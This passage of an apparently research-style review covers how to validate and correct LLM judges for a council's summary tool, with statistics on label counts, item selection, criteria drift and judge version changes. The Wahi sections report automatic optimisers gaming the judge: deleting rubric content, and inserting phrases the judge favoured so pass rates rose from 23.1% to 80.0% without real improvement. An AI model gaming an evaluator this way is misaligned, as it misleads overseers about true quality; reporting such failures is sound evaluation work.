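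In Arawjo's simulations of five-point scores, false positives were most common when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%. High agreement doesn't itself cause these errors, since the rate for a simulated judge without bias stayed near 5% throughout. But a team can't tell from an agreement figure whether its own judge is unbiased.

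Arawjo also shows this with 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their average scores for the four topics were nearly the same (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave the same essays. On 30 random essays per topic, this averaged judge had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which is high enough for many researchers to trust it.

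The judges' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. When Arawjo used the 120 human labels to correct the tests, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Arawjo then redrew the set of labelled essays 300 times. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as human labels alone. The raw judge scores produced the false finding in every draw, but the repeats add no evidence because those scores don't depend on which essays people label. Arawjo had picked four topics with nearly equal human scores, so the example shows that a careful team can be misled, but it doesn't show that most published findings are wrong.

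A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated example, a new prompt improved a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge preferred longer text. The judge's raw scores showed no improvement (−0.08 points), although its agreement with human labels was 0.83. With 15 human labels for each version of the prompt, the corrected estimate of the improvement was 1.43 points.

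### When a judge is worth using

Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests. It doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version or group in a comparison. The minimum of 15 is partly a judgement call. In the simulations, it was hardest at this minimum to limit false positives without also missing real differences.

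Arawjo's other rule is that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to be worth using, and that a team should aim for 0.4 or more. These thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.63.

| ρ² | Increase in effective sample size in the simulations |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | as little as 6% |
| 0.4 | 57% on average, at least 36% |
| 0.6 | about 130% |

The thresholds are for teams that want to use a judge to reduce the number of human labels they need to estimate or compare averages. They don't measure whether a judge can find the worst fifty summaries, and they don't account for prices, as Arawjo acknowledges. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores, a ρ² of 0.4 is equivalent to about 17 extra labels. At $10 each, the council would save $170, which might not cover the cost of setting up the judge. If the judge is already running, even a 10% saving could be worthwhile.

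The council can't apply these rules with much confidence. If it measures ρ = 0.5 on 50 summaries, ρ² is 0.25, but its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.47, so the judge could be too poor to use or comfortably good enough. Even with 200 labels and a measured ρ of 0.6, the council couldn't tell whether ρ² was above 0.4.

The corrected tests also depend on how the council collects its labels. It must choose the summaries at random within each group. If the tool and the staff summarise the same reports, people must rate both summaries of each report they label. The council can't tune the judge on the labelled summaries. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as rewording the prompt after looking at a few disagreements.

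A judge that matches people on all 30 labelled items could still be wrong on nearly 10% of the rest, but the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to each group, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, each by the smallest possible amount. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but adds some uncertainty.

### Bias correction with very few labels

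A team has to estimate λ, the weight it gives the judge's scores, from its human labels. With very few labels, the corrected average can be less precise than the average of the human labels alone.

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested this on more than 50,000 chatbot answers that people had marked as refusals or not. In each of 350 trials per sample size, they drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 other answers, estimated the refusal rate, and compared the estimate with the true rate. Over the whole dataset, the correction gave better estimates than human labels alone. For one chatbot it reduced the average error by about 30%, but for another it increased the error by up to 20%.

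They suspect that the correction failed because the judge's scores varied too little. The scores varied twice as much for the chatbot on which the correction worked. If the council's judge fails only 5% of summaries, a random ten would include none of them 60% of the time, and in that case the labels would give no information about λ. If the ten included one failure, λ would depend entirely on that summary.

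Eyre and Madras also derive a formula in which low variation makes the error much worse. The formula overstates this effect, so their experiments are better evidence. It omits a covariance term. The same λ multiplies both of the judge's averages, so part of the error in λ cancels out.

A weak correlation is the other danger. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and judge scores are plentiful, a standard result for regression gives the variance of the corrected estimate, relative to human labels alone, as

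(1 − ρ²) × (n − 2) / (n − 3)

The first factor shows how much the judge helps, and the rest shows how much is lost by having to estimate λ. The correction does worse than human labels alone when ρ² is less than 1/(n − 2).

| Human labels | Correction does worse if ρ is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.14 |

With 50 labels and ρ around 0.5, the council is safe by this rule. With ten labels and a useless judge, the typical error would be only 7% larger than with human labels alone. The 20% increase that Eyre and Madras found suggests that rare verdicts can increase the error more than a weak correlation does.

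The original version of the method, which always gives the judge full weight, can do worse than human labels alone even with many more labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, includes two such cases. In a study of deforestation, detecting the effect took 40 labels when a weak prediction model replaced a good one, compared with 35 for human labels alone. In a protein study that had fewer unlabelled items than labelled ones, it took 869 labels instead of 652.

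Eyre and Madras offer a simple remedy, which is to make λ smaller:

λ = covariance of judge and human scores / (variance of judge scores + α)

A positive α moves the estimate closer to the plain average of the human labels, and matters most when the judge's scores vary little. They choose α by testing different values on the labelled data. On the chatbot where the usual correction had increased the error by 20%, this version reduced it by about 10%. The improvement over human labels alone was greatest at around 20 labels, and with larger samples the two versions of the correction became almost identical. evalstats also reduces λ when labels are scarce, although this can slightly reduce precision when the judge is very good.

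### Errors that resampling can't reveal

All of these studies need something to treat as the truth, and a resampling study uses the human labels. If the raters all missed a wrong date, any subset that includes that text would repeat their mistake. In Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rewarded longer summaries. Their ratings would make a judge with the same preference look excellent, and resampling them a thousand times would show only that this result was stable.

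Simulations avoid this problem because researchers set the true labels themselves, but they must also make assumptions about the errors. In Calderon and colleagues' simulation, each person and the judge make mistakes independently. Real raters often find the same texts difficult, and a judge may have learned habits from text written by people like them. Shared mistakes raise agreement without improving accuracy. Arawjo modelled biases that earlier studies had found in judges, such as a preference for longer answers. The corrected tests should also work when the judge has unknown biases, if the labelled texts are chosen at random and labelled accurately, but the thresholds for ρ² may not hold for score patterns unlike the simulated ones.

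The published datasets also aren't much like planning summaries. SummEval contains short news articles. Both it and MT-Bench have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training and may agree with their labels more closely than they would with labels on new texts. The council could check part of this by asking a senior planning officer to recheck ten labelled summaries against the full reports. If the officer found several errors the raters had missed, the council should retrain its raters before it pays for another 50 labels.

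## Experiments on choosing which items people should rate

The calculations so far mostly assume that people rate a random sample of the council's summaries. A random sample can waste ratings, for example on a dozen near-identical summaries of loft conversions. The judge has already scored every summary, so the council could use those scores to pick more informative ones, but a non-random selection can distort the results.

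### Why random choice is the standard

In a random sample, every summary has the same chance of selection. The council may still draw an unrepresentative sample by chance, but the selection isn't biased, and the council can estimate the likely error with standard formulas. This holds even if the judge is useless, because the judge doesn't affect which summaries are chosen.

In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) examined 1,404 language-technology papers and found 270 in which people had rated only part of a dataset. Of these, 60.7% chose the items at random, and the rest didn't report how they chose them.

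With few labels, results depend heavily on which items happen to be drawn. If one summary in ten misstates the planning decision, a random sample of 50 will include five of them on average, but about one sample in nine will include two or fewer. Ruan and colleagues drew five random subsets from each of 16 datasets. On 14 of the datasets, the ranking of the systems differed between subsets. For coherence on SummEval, rankings from three random draws had Kendall correlations of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.33 with the ranking from the full data.

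They also warn that researchers can keep redrawing until they get a subset they like. The council can avoid suspicion of this by drawing its sample once, before rating starts, and keeping a record of the draw.

Their alternative sorts the items by predicted quality, divides them into equal groups and takes one from each, avoiding texts that resemble those already chosen. People rate this batch, a model uses the ratings to improve its predictions, and the process repeats. The method's correlation was 0.95 on SummEval coherence but only 0.33 on fluency, below the average of 0.42 for random selection. When Zouhar and colleagues tried it on translations, it did no better than random selection.

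It is also hard to improve on random choice when people label texts to train a classifier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection methods for detecting hate speech on TikTok, and none was reliably better than random choice.

### Choosing items that separate systems

Zouhar and colleagues had more success with simpler rules. They wanted to rank several systems that had processed the same inputs. An automatic metric scores every output, and a rule uses those scores or the outputs to estimate how useful each input would be. People then rate the outputs for the inputs with the highest estimates.

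The table shows how many items each rule needed to rank the systems as accurately as a random sample did, as a percentage of that sample's size.

| Inputs chosen | Translation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average metric score (the hardest) | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Metric scores vary most between systems | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Metric ranks the systems most nearly as it does overall | 71.4% | 70.6% |
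| Systems' outputs differ most from one another | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Item response theory | 87.2% | 99.5% |

Item response theory comes from the design of school exams. It models a system's score on an item as

expected score = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, c is the highest achievable score, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. For an item with b = 0.5 and c = 1, two systems with abilities of 0 and 1 have expected scores of 0.38 and 0.62 if a is 1. If a is 4, their expected scores are 0.12 and 0.88, so the item separates them much better. The rule picks the items with the largest a × b.

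The experiments support the claim that about 71 well-chosen items are as good as 100 random ones. This is narrower than the claim in the abstract, that about 70% of the test data is enough to match the result from all of it.

The savings also depend on the metric. With metrics that only match text strings, such as BLEU, the rules that relied on metric scores did about as well as random choice or worse. A team with a poor judge therefore has little to gain from using it to choose items.

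Most of these rules don't suit the council's monthly checks, because those rules compare several systems' outputs for each input and the council has only one tool. They would be useful if the council were choosing which model to run the tool on. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) studies how to choose which queries to annotate to find the best model, using 156 models and 23 datasets.

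### When fewer items don't cost less

Rating 15% fewer items saves less than 15% of the money if those items take longer to rate. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation data, the correlation between difficulty and rating time was 0.33. Suppose the council's rating times average ten minutes with a standard deviation of five, and it rates the hardest quarter of its summaries. If time rises in a straight line with difficulty and difficulty follows a bell curve, these summaries will take an average of about 12.1 minutes each. Rating 85 of them would take slightly longer than rating 100 random ones.

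Zouhar and colleagues advise against simply choosing the hardest items, partly for this reason. Choosing them can also be unfair, because if the team uses one system's outputs to find hard items, it will pick items that are hard for that system in particular, and the other systems will look better by comparison.

They also tried choosing the set of items with the greatest total usefulness within a fixed budget, estimating each item's cost from its length. They scored the result by comparing the confidence that one system was better than another based on the chosen items with the confidence based on the full dataset, averaged over all pairs of systems. A score of 100% would mean identical confidence for every pair.

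| Selection | Ignoring cost | Allowing for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Best of the five rules | 93.4% | 94.8% |

Taking cost into account improved random choice by more than any of the rules did on their own, presumably because choosing shorter items let the budget cover more of them. The real gain is probably smaller, because length is a poor guide to rating time. Copying this method would also be risky for the council, because it would end up rating mostly short planning reports when its tool may make more mistakes on long ones.

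### Matching the judges' agreement with each other

*Metric Match* addresses the council's problem of measuring how well one judge agrees with people. It uses other LLM judges in place of people when choosing which items people should rate.

1. Several judges score every item. The method calculates how well the judge being tested agrees with each of the others, and takes the average.
2. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows.
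3. It calculates the same average agreement on each subset and keeps the subset on which it is closest to the figure for the full set.
4. People rate that subset, and the judge's agreement with them is the estimate.

Suppose the council's judge has an average correlation of 0.70 with four other judges across all 3,000 summaries. The average is 0.82 on one random sample of 50 summaries and 0.71 on another. The method would choose the second sample, on the assumption that a sample that misrepresents agreement between judges is likely to misrepresent agreement with people too.

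The experiments used 15 sets of human annotations from four datasets, covering news summaries, stories and two kinds of medical text. Each of five judges took a turn as the one being tested, giving 75 combinations, with 5 to 50 labels. Compared with random choice, the method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7%. The reduction was 26.7% for the intraclass correlation (ICC) but only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha. On average, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to be as accurate as random choice. This is consistent with the square-root rule, under which an 18.7% reduction in error corresponds to needing about a third fewer labels.

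The paper also reports that the method beat random choice 84% of the time, but this compares errors averaged over 40 trials. In single trials, the method's estimate was closer to the truth only 54% of the time. A team pays for its labels once, so 54% is a better guide to what it can expect.

Both figures are consistent with the same modest improvement. If errors follow a bell curve and one method's typical error is 18.7% smaller, that method will have the smaller error in about 57% of single trials. Averaging the errors over 40 trials removes much of the luck, so the better method then has the smaller average error nearly 90% of the time. With 400 trials it would almost always have the smaller average, but it would be no more useful to the council.

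The advantage also shrank as budgets grew. These are the results for the ICC:

| Labels | Lower average error over 40 trials | Closer in a single trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 64% |
| 25 | 91% | 55% |
| 50 | 77% | 48% |

With 50 labels, the method was closer slightly less than half the time, but its average error was usually lower, probably because it avoided some of the worst draws.

A formula in the appendix shows how weak a guide the other judges are. If the method chooses among C subsets, and the chosen one ranks R-th on average for how closely it matches the true agreement with people, then

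chance of beating a random subset = 1 − R / (C + 1)

Choosing at random from 20 subsets gives an average rank of 10.5 and a 50% chance. A 53.8% chance corresponds to an average rank of 9.7, so using the other judges improves the average rank by less than one place.

#### The $1,041.67 saving

*Metric Match* estimates that the method could save $1,041.67 on MedVAL, a dataset of medical texts that people rate for safety. On this dataset, 25 chosen labels estimated the ICC as accurately as 50 random ones:

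(50 − 25) labels × 1/12 hour × $500 an hour = $1,041.67

The calculation assumes that each label takes five minutes and that raters earn $500 an hour, the top rate for oncologists. It also assumes a 50% reduction in labels, well above the average of 32.5%. At the average reduction, the saving on 50 labels would be about $677. The council, which pays a specialist $10 per summary, would save about $163, minus the cost of running several judges and setting up the method. In Unell and colleagues' earlier work, the best of seven selection methods improved the precision of the ICC by up to 41%, which is also a favourable case.

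#### Where the method fails

The method did badly where judges agreed poorly with people. In one set of annotations, on the outcomes reported in summaries of medical studies, the judges' average ICC with people was about zero, and the method beat random choice in only 20% of comparisons. This is a serious weakness because the method is least dependable for poor judges, which validation is meant to detect.

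The stand-in judges also need to be about as capable as the one being tested. When weak models helped choose items for testing a strong judge, the average error was 18% to 47% larger than with random choice. Weak models worked well when the judge being tested was also weak. The paper gives no way to predict the size of the gain before collecting labels.

### More labels where the judge is weak

If a judge is accurate on some kinds of summary and inaccurate on others, the council can use more of its labels on the kinds where the judge is inaccurate. This works well for estimating an average, where people's ratings only have to supply what the judge can't predict.

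Kim works through a case with two groups of 500 items. The judge predicts 80% of the variation in human scores in one group (ρ² = 0.8) and 30% in the other (ρ² = 0.3), and the investigator wants the precision of 200 human-only labels. If people rate a share p₁ of the first group and p₂ of the second, these shares have to satisfy

N/n* = 1 + (N₁/N)(1/p₁ − 1)(1 − ρ₁²) + (N₂/N)(1/p₂ − 1)(1 − ρ₂²)

N is the total number of items, N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n* is the target of 200. With equal shares, this becomes

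5 = 1 + 0.45 × (1/p − 1)

so p is 0.101, and people need to rate about 101 items.

In the cheapest plan, the share of each group that people rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ²). People rate 6.5% of the group where the judge is strong (33 labels) and 12.1% of the other group (61 labels). The total of 94 is seven fewer than an even spread would need, which saves $70 at $10 per label. Kim finds that the saving over an even spread is at most 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

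A bad split can add many more labels than a good one saves. In Kim's example, people rate 150 items from the strong group and 45 from the weak one. That takes 195 labels, more than twice the minimum needed for the same precision. The next table applies the formula to three ways of dividing 94 labels.

| Labels where judge is strong | Labels where judge is weak | Equivalent human-only labels |
|---|---|---|
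| 33 | 61 | 203 |
| 47 | 47 | 187 |
| 61 | 33 | 150 |

With 25 pilot labels in each of two groups as different as Kim's, the council would measure a higher correlation in the wrong group less than 1% of the time. If the correlations were 0.6 and 0.3, it would do so about 8% of the time, but spreading the labels evenly would then lose almost nothing. I would spread them evenly unless a pilot showed a large gap between the groups' correlations.

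Kim's formula assumes that human scores vary equally in both groups. If they don't, the number of labels for each group should depend on the typical size of the judge's errors after correction, rather than on its correlation with human scores. Suppose ρ² is 0.3 for summaries of loft conversions, but nearly all of them are good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The judge's typical error is then 0.4 × √0.7 = 0.33 points. For summaries of large developments, with ρ² = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.45 points, so they should get more labels even though the judge's scores correlate better with human scores for that group.

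#### Choosing summary by summary

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take this idea down to single items. Each item gets its own chance of selection, which is higher where the model is less certain of its prediction. The estimate of the average is

(1/N) × sum of [judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / chance of selection]

The second part applies only to items that people rate. As in Kim's estimator, dividing by each item's chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. It also allows valid confidence intervals, even though the sample contains many difficult items.

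A judge that is confident and wrong can distort the estimated average. Suppose the council gives a summary a one-in-500 chance of being rated by people because the judge seems sure that it deserves a 4. If people do rate it and give it a 1, that error counts 500 times and lowers the average for all 3,000 summaries by half a point.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) saw this problem in data from a US post-election survey. They trained a model on a small dataset, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. When they used those estimates to choose which people to survey, the results were less precise than when they chose at random.

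Their remedy is to mix the two sets of chances:

chance = (1 − m) × chance based on uncertainty + m × equal chance

With 50 labels, equal chances would give each summary a one in 60 chance of being labeled. At m = 0.5, the summary in the example would have a chance of about one in 107 instead of one in 500, and its error would lower the average by about 0.1 points instead of 0.5. The method picks m by estimating which mixture gives the most precise result, allowing for mistakes in that estimate. In large samples, if the method estimates the judge's errors well, the result is at least as precise as with either set of chances alone. With 50 labels, the council may not be able to estimate those errors well, so it should keep m close to 1.

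### How a chosen sample can mislead

A sample that ranks systems well can still give inaccurate average scores. On the translation data, the errors in systems' average scores were 3.5 to 7 times as large with samples chosen by Zouhar and colleagues' rules as with random samples.

Weighting can't correct this when a rule always takes the top 50 items, because the other items have no chance of selection and no rated item can represent them. *Metric Match* starts from random subsets, but the judges' scores then determine which subset people rate, and the method doesn't calculate each item's chance of selection. It is designed to reduce the typical error, even if that makes the estimates biased. The usual confidence interval for a correlation assumes a random sample, so the council couldn't rely on it here.

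Choosing summaries by the judge's scores can also make the judge look better than it is. Rating ten summaries at each score from 1 to 5 tests every score, but if the judge usually gives 3s and 4s, this also makes the scores in the sample more spread out than usual, which raises the correlation. If the variance of the judge's scores doubles and the errors stay the same size, a judge with a true ρ of 0.5 will have a measured correlation of about 0.63. The council would have to weight each label by the number of summaries it represents to get back to 0.5.

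Mistakes that all the judges share are harder to detect. If none of the judges notices when a summary gives the wrong date for a planning decision, they will all score those summaries highly, and a rule that selects items with low scores or disagreement will miss them. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that people may then never rate the outputs whose faults the metric misses. A random sample would include some of these outputs if they were at all common.

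The council can still use its judges to look for problems. People could rate 50 random summaries for validation and the monthly average, plus another ten on which several judges disagree most. The extra ten may reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover, but the council should leave them out of the average and the measured correlation.

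## Reports from use when criteria, judges or domains change

How long the council can keep using the same labels after calibrating its judge depends on what changes. If the planning officers change their minds about what makes a good summary, the old labels become wrong. If the council replaces the judge model, the labels are still right, but the correlation and correction calculated from them apply only to the old one. If the tool starts writing a different kind of summary, the labels describe texts that no longer matter much.

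### People revise their criteria as they rate

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people build automatic checks for a language model's output. All nine had built such systems at work and joined the study by answering a post on Twitter. Each thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. EvalGen proposes criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a judge's prompt. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. The task was to check 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known names from tweets.

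Grading changed what the participants were looking for, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of them also twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

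This is awkward for a team that writes its rubric, then buys all its labels before tuning. Suppose the officers have rated 20 of the council's 50 summaries when they decide that leaving out planning conditions should lower a score by one point. If 30% of summaries leave them out, six of the first 20 labels are a point too high. The average over all 50 is off by only 0.12 points, but a judge that follows the new rule will look wrong on those six summaries, and tuning will push it back towards the old rule. The officers need to re-rate the first 20, or treat them as practice from the start. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

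The sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect they never fully do, because people adapt them to the outputs they see and new models produce new faults. The study also had no comparison group working from a fixed rubric, so it can't show how much drift changes the labels or whether the later labels are better.

Later work is related but doesn't repeat the experiment. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people's judgements of chatbot answers drifted between two rounds, and that people merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. *RubricCraft* (2026) takes criteria drift as its starting point and derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at a task, without asking a user to grade the attempts.

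### Six rounds of rewriting a judge's prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of work with ten evaluation suites, nine of them for legal and commercial documents. In each calibration cycle, the judge scores items that already have reference scores, the team studies the mismatches, and a model rewrites the judge's prompt.

The six published rounds come from the tenth suite, in which the judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. It was the only suite with numerical scores to compare.

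| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

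Four rounds of work on the rubric did not improve agreement, which went from 25 of 54 directories in the first round to 23 in the fifth. The sixth round left the rubric alone and had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, and agreement rose to 28. This change is easy to make and probably worth trying, but the evidence for it is thin. Even if it fixed five directories and spoiled none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. The drop in average error is more encouraging, but it comes from single runs.

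Wahi also did not measure the improvement on fresh items, since every round used the same 54 directories. This matters because, in a separate result, a prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the reference scores on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set. If the 15 were part of the 54, the prompt matched about 41% of the rest.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so agreement on most of the suite means agreement with that model.

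The legal suites used decisions by human contract reviewers, and these also contained errors. A software fault recorded some clauses as acceptable although the reviewer's own comment said they weren't. The system under test lost marks for correctly objecting to missing tax clauses, and an automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from its prompt. In an early prototype of the code judge, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, the software filled in a 3 for each of them, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A person spotted the problem, but a check based only on average error would have accepted the change.

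Wahi is unusual in publishing these failures. A team that gives up on its judge has little reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make calibration look easier than it is. They also rarely include a comparison group. Nobody gave a second team the same labels and hours to use on something else, such as a better model, so the report can't show that the loop was a good use of either.

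Samples from working systems can also mislead. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), two researchers rechecked 234 database queries and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 148 (63%). They drew mainly from queries the judge had flagged, so 63% isn't its overall error rate, and the sample provides little information about the bad queries it let through.

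### When a new version replaces the judge

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect of upgrading an LLM judge. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Their scores allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
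|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

The correlation, ρ, never fell, even when Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. A team that monitored only ρ would have missed this shift and might have concluded that students were getting worse.

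A few labels can partly correct this kind of error. Across the 12 judges, the typical error on new essays was 191 points without correction. Subtracting the average gap measured on 10 essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. The labels don't have to be new, because the new version can score essays that people have already marked. Part of the remaining error may come from the human scores, since the essay-marking websites that supplied them don't say who marked the essays.

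A team can detect the change without human labels. If both versions score the same 20 essays, a standard paired test detects four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, takes about 100 essays. The test requires the old version's scores, and saving them is safer than relying on being able to run the old model again. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

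A new version can also rank texts differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals, and 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of this was noise, since running the same version twice also changes the list. Switching to the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points to the change from noise alone.

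A change in ranking can be an improvement. Two of the three new versions were better than their predecessors at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. The third, Mistral Small 3.2, still wrote comments specific to each proposal but gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no correction can recover a ranking from its scores.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on 48 items of known quality. If the scores have bunched together, the team would reject the new version. If not, but the order of the items has changed by more than it does between repeat runs, the team would rescore everything with the new version. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the team would recalibrate.

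Upgrades don't always make this much difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in how often they picked the better of two answers. A shift like Sonnet's wouldn't show up in that measure, because a judge that becomes harsher on both answers still picks the same one. A judge built from weighted metrics may be more fragile, since AutoMetrics lost accuracy when a different model applied its metrics.

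Providers may also change a model without announcing it. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled texts and has the current judge rescore them, one at a time, among new texts. The fixed texts and their labels stay the same, so if the gap between judge and human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

In simulations with a real switch between two Gemini models, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries when it had 200 labelled texts and one was rescored for every five new texts. Detection typically took about 500 new texts. With 50 labelled texts and one rescored for every 20 new texts, the method detected the change in only 7% of runs. The task was much harder than Sunkavalli's test because the shift was small and the date of the change was unknown. Repeating an ordinary significance test after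 every score is not a reliable alternative, because on the chatbot data it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

### When the texts change

The council might want to reuse its correction for summaries of licensing applications. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this kind of transfer on eight tasks, including maths, coding and summarisation. The judges gave a probability that each answer was correct. One correction, temperature scaling, has a single number to estimate:

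corrected odds = (judge's odds)^(1/T)

With T = 2, a judge's probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Platt scaling adds a second number that raises or lowers all the odds. The table shows how often each correction made the probabilities less accurate.

| Correction | Fitted to 24 answers from another task | Fitted to 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
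| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's main comparison, 34% against 9%, changes the method as well as the labels. New labels made only a modest difference with temperature scaling but a large one with Platt scaling, presumably because the second parameter it fits depends on how often answers are correct, which varies from task to task.

The primary judges were small, and automatic rules supplied nearly all the labels, so calibration might transfer differently with human ratings. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Platt scaling fitted on another task made its probabilities less accurate on average, and 16 labels from the new task improved them.

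Afrin and Shihab tried to use the difference in accuracy between two tasks to predict whether a correction from one would fail on the other, but the correlation was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. They also devised a test that can prove a correction has failed, but with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of the failures. The council would do better to use its first 16 labels for a new correction.

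Even then, one correction may not suit every text, as BiGGen Bench showed with its separate rubrics. The original labels also may not have matched real use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that researchers can build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes, in which case the mix of texts differs from the mix it will normally score.

A correction fitted in one language may not work in another. Sunkavalli's judges scored school essays in both Portuguese and English. Llama 3.3 70B was too generous in Portuguese by 3% of the scale (30 points out of 1,000), but too harsh in English by an average of 19%. Applying the Portuguese correction to the English scores would have lowered them further. The exams, rubrics and markers also differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it is a good reason to collect new labels.

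The texts also change when the council moves its tool to a new model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers. On olympiad-style maths, all the judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers. The newer answers may be harder to judge, so it is fairer to compare these judges with ones retrained on the newer answers. Retraining improved accuracy by between almost nothing and 7.6 percentage points. The labels came from known solutions, so the study doesn't show how many human ratings a similar gain would take.

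A team can also cause the change by improving its product against the judge. In one of Wahi's suites, an optimiser found phrases that the judge scored highly and made the system include them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faults. If the council's staff rewrite the tool's prompt until its scores go up, they can't tell from the old labels whether the new summaries are better, so people have to rate some of them.

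### A schedule for rechecking the council's judge

These reports support a simple routine, though none tested it as a whole. The costs below assume $10 for one specialist to rate one summary.

| When | What the council does | Ratings sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main labelling | Two officers rate the same 20 summaries and settle the criteria | 40 | $400 |
| Every month | One officer rates 20 random new summaries | 240 a year | $2,400 |
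| A new judge version | Both versions score the 50 labelled summaries | 0 | Judge calls only |
| A new kind of summary, or a new model writing them | One officer rates 30 of the new summaries | 30 | $300 |
| Once a year | An officer rates 20 old summaries again without seeing the old scores | 20 | $200 |

The first year costs $3,300 with one new kind of summary, mostly for the monthly ratings. If the council already has people rate about 150 random summaries a month to estimate average quality, it can use those ratings instead, and the first year costs $900.

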